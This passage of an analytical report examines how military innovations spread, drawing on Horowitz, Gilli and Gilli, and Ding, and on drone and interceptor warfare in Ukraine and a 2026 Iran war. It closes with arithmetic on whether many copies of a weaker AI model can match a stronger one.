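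The sample also leaves out rivals who conceded without fighting. In 1853 and 1854 the American commodore Matthew Perry brought steam-powered warships to Japan and obtained, without a battle, a treaty opening two ports.

Alvarado later planned an invasion of China from the Mexican coast, but he died in a fight in western Mexico before he could sail. Carballo told the Daily Journal that the Spaniards seemed convinced their approach would work in China too. Ming fleets had already driven off the Portuguese near Canton in 1521 and 1522.

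## Studies of how military innovations spread

The value of a technological lead depends on how long rivals need to catch up and how quickly the leader can turn an invention into something its forces can use. Rivals can catch up by buying the technology, as Ethiopia did with modern rifles before Italy attacked in 1896, or by building it, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb four years after the United States. Political scientists disagree about what slows rivals and leaders down. Michael Horowitz emphasises money and reorganisation, Andrea and Mauro Gilli emphasise engineering, and Jeffrey Ding looks beyond the armed forces to the whole economy.

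### Money and reorganisation

Horowitz, who later coined the term "precise mass", developed *adoption-capacity theory* in a 2010 book. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book by FPRI, an American research institute, a state needs both enough money to buy or build a military innovation and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

These two demands lead to different patterns of adoption:

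| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly, so the lead is short | Goes first to flexible groups, even poor ones (suicide bombing) |
| Expensive | Spreads among rich states (nuclear weapons) | Few adopters, so the lead can last for decades (carrier warfare) |

Adopting nuclear weapons takes little reorganisation because an air force with bombers can use them to carry atomic bombs. Horowitz expects reorganisation to be hardest for armed services that are old, experiment little and define their main task narrowly.

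Carrier warfare required a lot of money and major organizational change. Carriers, their aircraft and their escorts were expensive, but the organizational change was harder. Navies saw their main task as winning gun battles between battleships, with aircraft as scouts. To use carriers as the main striking force, a navy had to train and promote aviators and build the rest of the fleet around them. Britain had the first ship with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but that year it also handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain control of them until 1939. By then the United States and Japan had caught up with Britain and in some respects passed it.

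CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the American and Japanese navies both had the best carrier technology of the time and that the Americans won a decisive advantage by organising better around it. This is doubtful for the first months of the war. Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when the American navy still mostly used its carriers singly or in pairs. The United States also built far more carriers than Japan, so the final result is weak evidence of which navy had reorganised better.

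The Soviet Union is a clearer example of a state struggling to adopt an innovation. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, recounts that the Soviet navy had money and experts who had learned from Germany's experience, yet never built a carrier comparable to America's. The review attributes this partly to the organisation that a dominant navy required after 1945. But the Soviet Union was a land power with less need for carriers, and it spent heavily on submarines and missiles that could sink them. A state that doesn't adopt an innovation may be unable to, or it may have chosen to spend the money on something more useful to it.

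A rival can also look for an ally that has the weapon. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts who will have an innovation more directly than who will win a war. A power that only wants to avoid defeat may not need its own version of the enemy's best weapon if it can stop that weapon cheaply.

### Weapons too complex to copy

Horowitz wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote this as an example of a common mistake. They accept that it was true before the First World War but argue that weapons have since become so complex that even a rich state with stolen designs will struggle to reproduce them. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in a *Correspondence* (2019) with Gilli and Gilli.

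A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances are also tiny. On the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch spoiled its protection against radar. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

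An imitator needs what Gilli and Gilli call *absorptive capacity*: laboratories, test ranges, precise machine tools and a workforce that has built similar things before. Soviet spies obtained information on how Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Civilian industry is also less help than it was in the First World War, when car makers could switch to making aircraft engines. A modern car plant has little that is useful for building a stealth fighter.

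The imitator also lacks *tacit knowledge*, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Even the original maker can lose it. When the United States tried to reproduce a nuclear warhead material it had made in the 1980s, few records existed and most of the experts had left. Reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million. Hiring a defector is little use for copying a project like the F-35, because more than 6,000 engineers worked on it and each knew a small part.

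Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 with the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that made the new ship fast. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years, some with better armour and guns. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

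China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters, and that China got hold of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The resulting J-20 entered service around 2017, but its engines were underpowered and it was easier to detect from the side and rear than the American F-22. China also struggled to copy older Russian aircraft. At one point the engines in its version of the Su-27 needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 in the original.

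China saved little money by imitating the American F-22 fighter. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a Chinese J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They calculate a saving of 14% to 20%, but these prices imply 16% to 30%.

Part of the difference between three years and 20 may come from the imitators' starting points rather than the weapons. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the late 1990s was still poor. Gilli and Gilli also had to rely on anonymous sources for some of the J-20's faults, and inferred the quality of its radar software from reports about its flight controls.

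### What China has built since

*The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20 fighters in 2020 and was building 20 a year. By late 2025 it was building about 120 a year, and on that trend it would have around 1,000 in service by 2030. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports one specialist's view that China had probably received about 500 by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s, 143 of them assigned to combat units.

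China's engines have since improved too, and it now builds the J-20 with them instead of Russian ones. RUSI describes the newer J-20A as technologically mature. In 2025 China also flew at least two prototypes of more advanced fighters.

The J-20 has never fought an F-22, so how good it is in combat remains uncertain. In 2022 the head of the American air force in the Pacific said it was nothing to lose much sleep over. But for 185 F-22s to match 500 J-20s, each F-22 would have to be 2.7 times as effective as a J-20 under the linear law and about 7.3 times under the square law. The United States also has several hundred F-35s, so these figures are not a forecast of a war between the two air forces.

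The record supports Gilli and Gilli on delay. Even with extensive espionage, the J-20 entered service 11 or 12 years after the F-22, and the mature version took longer. They never claimed that China was bound to fail, but their article gave little reason to expect that output would rise sixfold in five years. Complexity seems to have protected the American lead while China was building its aircraft industry, but much less once that industry existed.

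The United States stopped making F-22s in 2011. A 2017 study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, and Gilli and Gilli cite it to show that imitation is hard even for the original maker. The finding also means that a leader can lose the ability to build more of its best weapon. A larger power that learns slowly but keeps building can then overtake it in numbers, even if each aircraft is still somewhat worse.

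### The power that spreads a technology

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about economic power, which develops over decades. Ding argues that the country that spreads a *general-purpose technology* most widely through its economy gains the most, whoever invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other inventions more valuable.

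The United States overtook Britain, even though Germany led innovation in chemicals in the late nineteenth century and had the most celebrated scientists. Theories that emphasise new industries would have made Germany the likely winner. Ding attributes the American success largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through many industries and raised productivity in each. This spread depended more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the new methods than on a few brilliant inventors. Ding gives a similar explanation for Japan's failure to overtake the United States after the 1980s. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy.

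A lead in one industry can still matter in a war. In 1914 the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it used for explosives, but German chemists' new method of making ammonia from air kept its guns supplied. Without this invention, Germany might have lost the war much sooner.

The main criticism of Ding's theory is that it explains the past better than it guides choices. In the published discussion *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner argues that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that its benefits may take decades to appear. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding infers which institutions are good at spreading technology partly from the fact that it spread. Ding replies that researchers can count how many different fields mention a technology in their patents.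 This may identify a promising technology, but not the country that will use it best.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure, which is that it had too few people. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, but Ding's figure of about half is closer for 1990. Kang reasons that China, with four times America's population, could match the American economy with a quarter of America's income per head. Ding prefers Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per head, under which China would need half of America's income per head.

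### How long past leads lasted

The table compares the leader's first version of a weapon with a later counterpart in a rival's hands or from a rival's factories.

| Innovation | Leader | Later counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Stealth aircraft of any kind | United States, F-117, 1983 | China, J-20, 2016–17 | 33–34 years |
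| Stealth fighter for air combat | United States, F-22, 2005 | China, J-20, 2016–17 | 11–12 years |
| Satellite-guidance kits for ordinary bombs | United States, first used in war in 1999 | Russia, in massed use from 2024 | about 25 years |
| Armed drones | United States, first used in war in 2001 | Chinese-made drones in Iraqi strikes, 2015 | at most 14 years |

The J-20 is 33 years late if the innovation is stealth, or 11 years late if it is a particular kind of stealth fighter. For drones, the table gives a date of use in war, and China had built armed drones before Iraq used them. For bombs, the table counts only satellite-guidance kits, because the United States had already used laser-guidance kits in Vietnam. Russia also had guided bombs long before 2024, but in much smaller numbers. RUSI reports that Russian aircraft now drop hundreds of bombs with wing and guidance kits every week,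 often from at least 60 kilometres away.

Complexity alone cannot explain these gaps. A bomb with a guidance kit is far simpler than a stealth fighter, but Russia took longer to use such bombs in quantity than China took to field its own stealth fighter after the F-22. Russia could probably have fielded the bombs sooner if it had made them a priority. The invasion of Ukraine gave it a pressing reason to do so, after Ukrainian air defences had inflicted heavy losses on its aircraft.

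All these gaps are longer than the advanced power's one-year lead in AI. If its AI helped design weapons as hard to copy as stealth fighters, its advantage in weapons could outlast its advantage in AI. But the leader also needs time to build them. The F-22 became operational about 20 years after the project started, and a one-year head start on a project that long would help little. For the lead to matter more, AI would have to shorten the leader's development time greatly without letting the rival shorten its own as much.

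### Copying a model and copying an army

AI spreads differently from aircraft because a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Gilli and Gilli support their argument by quoting a line that Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, wrote with colleagues: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In this respect a model is easier to copy than a dreadnought, because its weights are written down in full and a thief can use them without knowing how the developer chose the training data or fixed the faults.

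Making the next model is harder than copying an existing one. Developers learn from failed training runs and may not record every reason for their choices. Training a frontier model also requires scarce chips. The larger power, with three times its rival's computing capacity, would be well placed to use a stolen model or work out the rival's methods. A poorer state that stole the same model might be unable to run enough copies or train a successor.

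Gilli and Gilli expected AI to make imitation harder still, because autonomous weapons add software and sensors to already complicated machines. They also wrote that machine learning could complement human intuition in engineering but not replace it. That judgement is now out of date, which matters for their theory because if AI systems can do the work of experienced engineers, a country may no longer need decades to train them. Some engineering knowledge isn't written down, though, so the AI would still have to gain it by building prototypes and watching them fail. Access to test ranges and factories would then limit progress, which again favours the larger power.

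Under Horowitz's theory, whether resources or a technological lead would matter more depends on what an armed force wants AI to do. A program that summarises reports costs little once the model is trained and changes few jobs, so it should spread quickly and give only a short advantage. A force that lets software direct thousands of drones needs new units, new training and officers willing to give up some control. Few armed forces may manage that, and the first to do so could keep its lead even after rivals have an equally good model. Neither the more advanced power nor the larger one has an obvious advantage in making these changes, because a large, old military may have more money for experiments but also more people who oppose them.

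Ding's theory favours whichever power uses AI more widely. The larger power could gain more from using a year-old model in every factory than its rival gains from using the latest model in a few laboratories. But spreading AI this widely depends on training many human engineers, which takes years. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers and so helps to spread itself. If AI can write the software and teach the staff that a company needs to use it, the decades of delay in Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide to how fast it will spread.

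### Armed forces and AI

Military adoption of AI started well before today's models. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, and it later grew into a system for combining intelligence and choosing targets. In 2025 NATO bought a version of it only six months after setting out what it needed. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff.

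Buying access can thus be quick, but it does not necessarily change how forces fight. Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's office for assessing future military competition, thought that technology makes a military revolution possible, but that the revolution happens only when armed forces develop new ways to operate and often new organisations. In an analysis that predates the latest systems, CSET found that neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces because of AI. Military data were often incomplete or hard to use, and models could fail in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy misled them.

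The American use of AI against Iran in 2026 makes part of that assessment out of date, since the systems were good enough for a major air campaign. It is weaker evidence of reorganisation, because an air force that finds and ranks targets faster can still fight much as it did in 1991. CSET suggests looking for tests that commanders trust and for new doctrine (the official guidance on how forces should fight) that changes training and future units. Neither can be inferred from the number of staff with access to a chatbot.

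War can speed up this kind of change. According to RUSI, Russian fighters and air-defence crews struggled in 2022 to avoid interfering with each other. From mid-2023, Ukrainians increasingly saw Russian long-range missile batteries working with radar aircraft, and later with fighters, to attack targets the batteries could not detect alone. These changes took one to three years of fighting, in a military with rigid command. An advanced power with a one-year lead in AI might need most of that year to learn to use the technology in combat.

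## Recent wars with drones and AI

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and both armies now use millions of cheap drones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a much poorer country with thousands of missiles and drones. Both wars show what happens when large numbers of cheap weapons meet sophisticated ones, though neither sets a larger power against a more advanced one. Russia is bigger than Ukraine but has broadly similar technology, and the United States has more resources and better technology than Iran. Most of the figures come from governments at war, or from analysts who rely on them, so they are less precise than they look.

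### Precise mass

Precise mass, Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap but accurate weapons, has become possible because guidance electronics now cost very little. Davis calculates that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13% of what the American army's portable model cost in 1980. Each fall in price leads to new uses and more buyers, whose purchases pay for further improvements.

The best-known result is the *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, a small racing aircraft with an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it into the target using video from its camera. Davis estimates that more than 130 of them cost as much as one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. If only one in ten hits, an army gets 13 hits for the price of one missile. The drone's charge is small, though, and *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the American research institute CNAS, found that FPV drones disable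 tanks more often than they destroy them. Even if an army needed four drone hits to match one Javelin, the drones would still cost only about a third as much.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that war is increasingly different, but he dislikes calling the change revolutionary and says that not everything has changed.

### Drones by the million

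Estimates of Ukraine's drone output vary widely. In June 2026 a senior defence official put it at four million a year (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). A month later President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a figure of 10 million, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The most recent estimate, made in November by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, is eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026, not counting interceptors, heavy bombers and winged drones (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The same article cites the Ukrainian general staff's estimate that Russia planned to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than the year before. If these figures are right, Ukraine makes at least as many FPV drones as Russia,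 a much larger country.

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French study cited in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (The Star, 2026). A Latvian intelligence service put their share at 70% to 80% on both sides in January 2026 (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported a higher share, 96%, for Russian casualties in March (*96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones*, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026).

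These numbers give a crude estimate of how many drones it takes to cause a casualty. An FPV drone normally makes one attack and is lost whether it hits or misses, so production is a rough guide to losses. At Firsov's rate, Ukraine would have made about seven million by late October, or 23 for every Russian casualty in the ministry's count. The true figure could be quite different, because some drones attacked vehicles, some were still in storage, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. But most FPV drones probably fail to hit anyone, which an army can accept because each one costs only several hundred dollars.

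Long-range drones fly hundreds of kilometres to attack cities, power stations and factories. The most common Russian ones are versions of the Iranian Shahed. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones in November 2026 and that Ukraine stopped about 82% of them. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month. That is hard to reconcile with *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026), which put Ukrainian production of long-range drones in August at about 300 a day, or 9,000 a month. Either Ukraine had expanded production very quickly, or the Russian figure is inflated or includes smaller drones.

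Long-range drone attacks can succeed even when many of the drones are lost. In *Precise mass in action*, Plichta found that Ukraine's attacks from June 2022 to January 2025 did severe harm to Russia even though air defences could shoot the drones down.

### Interceptors and jet engines

The drone war over Ukraine's cities in 2026 shows how quickly each side can counter the other's advantage. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi tracked it week by week in *A war of drones* (2026). Ukraine tested interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in early 2026. The interceptors flew nearly 55% more combat missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched about 2,500 drones in one week of May, but its attacks then became noticeably smaller. *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against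 Russia* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) described a significant shift in Ukraine's favour.

The shift did not last long. Russia had been preparing jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster and harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate these drones.

Ukraine has since reversed much of the fall in its interception rate. The table's figures for September and December come from Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*; those for October from the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2026), *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*; and those for late November from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. All of these figures are official Ukrainian claims.

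| 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other long-range drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | – |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | at least 80% | 95–100% |

When Ukraine stopped 55% of the jets, Russia had to launch 2.2 for each one that got through. Now that Ukraine stops 80%, Russia has to launch five. In about three months, better defences had the same effect as Russia cutting its jet launches by more than half.

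In the table, 34% of jet-powered drones got through in October, compared with 11% of ordinary Shaheds, so one jet was worth about three ordinary drones. If both did equal damage on arrival, a jet would be the better purchase if it cost less than three times as much. By December a jet was worth at least four ordinary drones, because Ukraine had also become better at stopping the ordinary ones.

Each advantage lasted a few months, whereas China took 11 or 12 years to answer the F-22. A drone is much simpler to copy or counter than a stealth fighter, and both countries are at war, so they have strong reason to hurry. A single invention would therefore give the advanced power little benefit in such a contest. A year's lead in AI could be worth much more if it let that power produce a new countermeasure every month.

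### Why neither side has won

Copying is part of the explanation. CNAS says that Ukraine pioneered explosive FPV drones and that Russia was using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive by the summer of 2023. Anyone can buy most of the parts, so neither army can keep a good design to itself for long. Both can also replace the drones they lose. CNAS found that they preferred buying more cheap drones to protecting each one against jamming, which would have raised the price considerably.

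Drones also make it dangerous to assemble an attacking force. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers at the start of the war and now have two to four. A group that small may slip into a trench, but it can hardly break through a front and keep advancing, which is the difficulty Davis derived from the salvo model. Russia's larger population helps it replace casualties, but Russia cannot easily concentrate its greater numbers in one place.

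McCabe (2026), in *Russian Blood and Treasure*, estimated in July that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties, including 450,000 dead, for marginal gains in territory. The Latvian report concluded that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough.

But drones only partly explain the stalemate. According to another article in Foreign Affairs, both armies lost many of their tanks and elite troops early in the war. Neither has been able to mount large attacks combining different kinds of forces since mid-2023. Neither side controls the air, so small drones do work that aircraft might otherwise do.

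Innovation has had a clearer effect at sea. In about two years Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and damaged dozens more with explosive drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Russia's larger fleet did not prevent these losses, despite Tangredi's rule that bigger fleets win. But Ukraine was preventing Russia from using the sea freely, which takes much less than controlling the sea, while on land Ukraine needs to recover territory.

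### The war with Iran

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in the 39 days before the ceasefire of 8 April. Foreign Affairs reported that the attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million flying radar station of which the United States has only 15 left.

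*Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, nevertheless judges the defence largely successful. Some attacks got through, causing casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they did not reduce American and allied operations. Interceptors were the main resource the defenders used up. The Patriot system can shoot down aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles, while THAAD is designed for ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. All the figures in the table are CSIS estimates, taken from *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) and Stars and Stripes (2026).

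| Interceptors | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 2,330 | about 360 (later estimate: 452) |
| Used in the 39 days | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Left in July 2026 | 759–827 | 234–278 |

The THAAD figures are consistent only if the prewar stock was closer to the later estimate, in which case the United States had used between 38% and 48% of it. But CNN put the share at nearly 80% in August, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026). The Patriot estimates agree more closely, and by July only about a third of the original stock was left. Fighting had resumed by then, as Gulf News' *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns* (2026) reported.

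The American attack also used up advanced weapons, including at least 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a third of the US stock. The IISS, a London-based institute, expects it to take three years or more to replenish the most depleted types. The United States also used interceptors of the kind that protect its forces and allies in the western Pacific, which weakened it against China. But analysts in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) thought it could still escalate to a full-scale war with Iran.

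The better-equipped side controlled the air and lost very few people, but it did not destroy Iran's ability to shoot back. Fox News reported that the director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in May that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. According to the introduction to Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026), Iran "appears to have emerged with the advantage".

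That judgement depends heavily on what each side wanted. Iran needed only to survive and keep threatening its neighbours and their shipping. It lies beside the Strait of Hormuz, which it still controlled in June. Better American missiles could not change the geography, and air power alone was unlikely to bring down a government. Cheap weapons helped Iran hold out, but they only partly explain the result.

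### What it costs to stop a drone

Analysts often compare the two sides' spending with the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is the price of the defender's interceptor divided by the price of the weapon it stops. Small Wars Journal puts the latest Patriot interceptor at $3.9 million. Estimates for a Shahed drone range from about $35,000 down to $7,000. At the higher price, the ratio is

3,900,000 / 35,000 ≈ 111

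The defender therefore spends $111 for every dollar the attacker spends. At $35,000 each, Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, roughly the price of 40 Patriot interceptors. Cheaper interceptors reduce the defender's cost. The table assumes that one shot is enough to destroy each drone.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio, Shahed at $35,000 | Ratio, Shahed at $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
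| Patriot | $3.9 million | 111 | 557 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Firing a Patriot at a Shahed is close to the worst case for the defender. In the Iran war, American forces relied heavily on Patriots against ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones and which cheaper interceptors cannot stop.

The ratio also leaves out the value of the drone's target, so it is 111 whether a Shahed is heading for a parked E-3 worth $300 million or an empty warehouse worth $100,000. Suppose a Patriot is certain to stop the drone. Firing it to protect the E-3 is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise have more than a 1.3% chance of destroying the aircraft, because 1.3% of $300 million is $3.9 million, the price of the Patriot. Firing it to protect the warehouse is a waste even if the drone would otherwise be certain to hit.

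If the interceptor takes three years to replace, the defender must weigh firing it now against the protection it could give later. If keeping it in reserve has a 5% chance of saving another E-3 from a ballistic missile, it is worth $15 million to the defender. Firing it at the drone then makes sense only if the drone has more than a 5% chance of destroying its target. An attacker can exploit this by sending cheap drones to use up interceptors before the missiles arrive, as CNAS found Russia did.

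For a rich country, the time it takes to produce interceptors may therefore matter more than their price. The United States could afford to spend several billion dollars on Patriots in 39 days, but replacements take about three and a half years to arrive, according to Small Wars Journal. A larger power fighting a more advanced rival would have the same problem if its factories made the wrong weapons or could not expand in time.

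### Is the American advantage disappearing?

In *Losing the War of the Future*, the Foreign Affairs article on the Iran war, CNAS analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are eroding the technological advantage that the United States has used since the 1940s to make up for its enemies' greater numbers. It relied first on nuclear weapons and then on stealth, satellites and guided bombs. In 2014 the Pentagon started a third such effort, meant to offset Chinese and Russian numbers with robots and AI. Scharre thinks this one will fail because the United States cannot keep the technology to itself. Drones use commercial parts, and AI companies develop their models for a worldwide market, where competitors quickly imitate them.

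Scharre also finds the United States bad at making things cheaply. A Pentagon programme announced in 2023 aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The American army is buying 50,000 drones, while Ukraine, with an economy 1/140th the size, makes four million a year by the lower estimate. The Pentagon plans to produce 340,000 by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. So the size of a country's economy is a poor guide to how many of a particular weapon it makes, at least in the first years.

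If everyone has similar technology, Scharre expects the advantage to go to the armed forces that learn to use it best, much as Horowitz's adoption theory predicts. He cites Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. Scharre still thinks resources and a lead matter. He compares total computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, and he would restrict China's access to chips. He also hopes to stretch a three-month lead in AI models to 18 months, which would give the American military more time to adopt them.

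The strongest evidence for Scharre is the damage Iran did to distant bases and expensive aircraft. It shows that a weaker state can hurt the United States more than before, but not that the two are evenly matched. American forces lost aircraft and radars but could still attack targets throughout the war.

CNAS, Scharre's institute, was more cautious in 2024, concluding that drones add to artillery and air forces without replacing them, and that shells carry more explosive than drones and arrive in larger salvos. Its view of artillery now looks weaker, because drones cause most of the casualties. Its view of air forces has held up better. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones but are short of missiles. Ukraine also still needs better defences against ballistic missiles, because its cheap interceptors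 cannot stop them.

The article on airpower in Foreign Affairs adds that small drones have done so well in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the skies. An air force with that control could bomb the workshops, vehicles and crews that the drones depend on. This is a good reason to doubt that FPV drones would be as dominant in every war. It applies less to long-range drones, since Iran kept launching those despite facing the world's most powerful air force. A state that can afford both cheap and expensive weapons would probably want a mixture, keeping the expensive ones for targets that the cheap ones cannot reach.

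### What AI has added

Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. The main use of onboard AI is *terminal guidance*, which takes over when jamming cuts the link to the pilot and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Ukraine also has drones that can travel up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. The software for both tasks is far smaller than the leading AI models. Davis calculates that a drone carrying a powerful AI chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds, which is why most drones rely on a computer on the ground for heavy analysis.

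The gain from such guidance is easy to express as a number of extra drones. Suppose jamming defeats 60 of every 100 drones just before they hit, and the software lets half of those hit anyway. Hits rise from 40 to 70, the same increase the army would get from buying 75% more drones without the software. The real gain could be much smaller or larger. Measuring it would require hit rates for similar drones with and without the software on the same part of the front, and neither army has much reason to publish them.

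In the Iran war, AI was used mainly at headquarters. The American military's Maven system used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, even while commanders were redirecting aircraft in flight. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of such models in combat. The models may have helped the Americans strike so many targets so quickly, but the Americans had run large air campaigns without them before, and faster targeting did not solve their political problem.

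The United States had better AI than Iran, but the gap in available models was smaller than the gap in wealth. Scharre cites an estimate from October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the leading ones. Iran could in principle have used these downloadable models, though it had much less computing power. The AI gap between Russia and Ukraine was smaller still, since both mostly used AI for narrow tasks such as recognising vehicles.

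In August, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether the American military could transform itself with AI in the near future. In both wars, AI was one tool among many, and people still designed most of the weapons and chose how to fight. Neither war tested what would happen if one side's AI could invent new weapons and tactics faster than the other side could counter them.

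## Experiments on whether more AI can replace better AI

If the larger power has three times as many chips as its rival but a model that is a year behind, it could run roughly three times as many copies. No war has shown whether the extra copies would make up for the weaker model, but researchers can test part of the question cheaply by giving a weak model many attempts at a task and comparing the result with one attempt by a stronger model. The number of attempts the weak model needs to match the stronger one varies enormously from task to task.

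### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding each time it tries a task. It fails with probability 1 − p and, if the attempts are independent, fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
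|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible |

When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts depends almost entirely on p times k. If the advanced power's model succeeds 3% of the time and the larger power's 1%, then 100 attempts by the first and 300 by the second both give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Three times as many attempts make up for a success rate one-third as high, as under Lanchester's linear law. But if the weaker model has no chance of success, running more copies doesn't help.

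Under the formula, a success counts even if nobody notices it, but a thousand proposed ways to break a code are useful only if someone can identify the one that works.

It also assumes that failures have no consequences, which may not be true in a conflict. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the enemy, who then permanently removes the opportunity. An attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or alerts the enemy will succeed with probability p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)), where p is its chance of success per attempt. For a model with a 1% chance per attempt, that is only 17%, even with unlimited copies. A model with a 3% chance gets 38%, and one with a 10% chance gets 69%. The larger power could avoid part of this problem by making all its attempts at once, before the enemy can react, or by spreading them over targets that don't share warnings.

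### What repeated sampling has achieved

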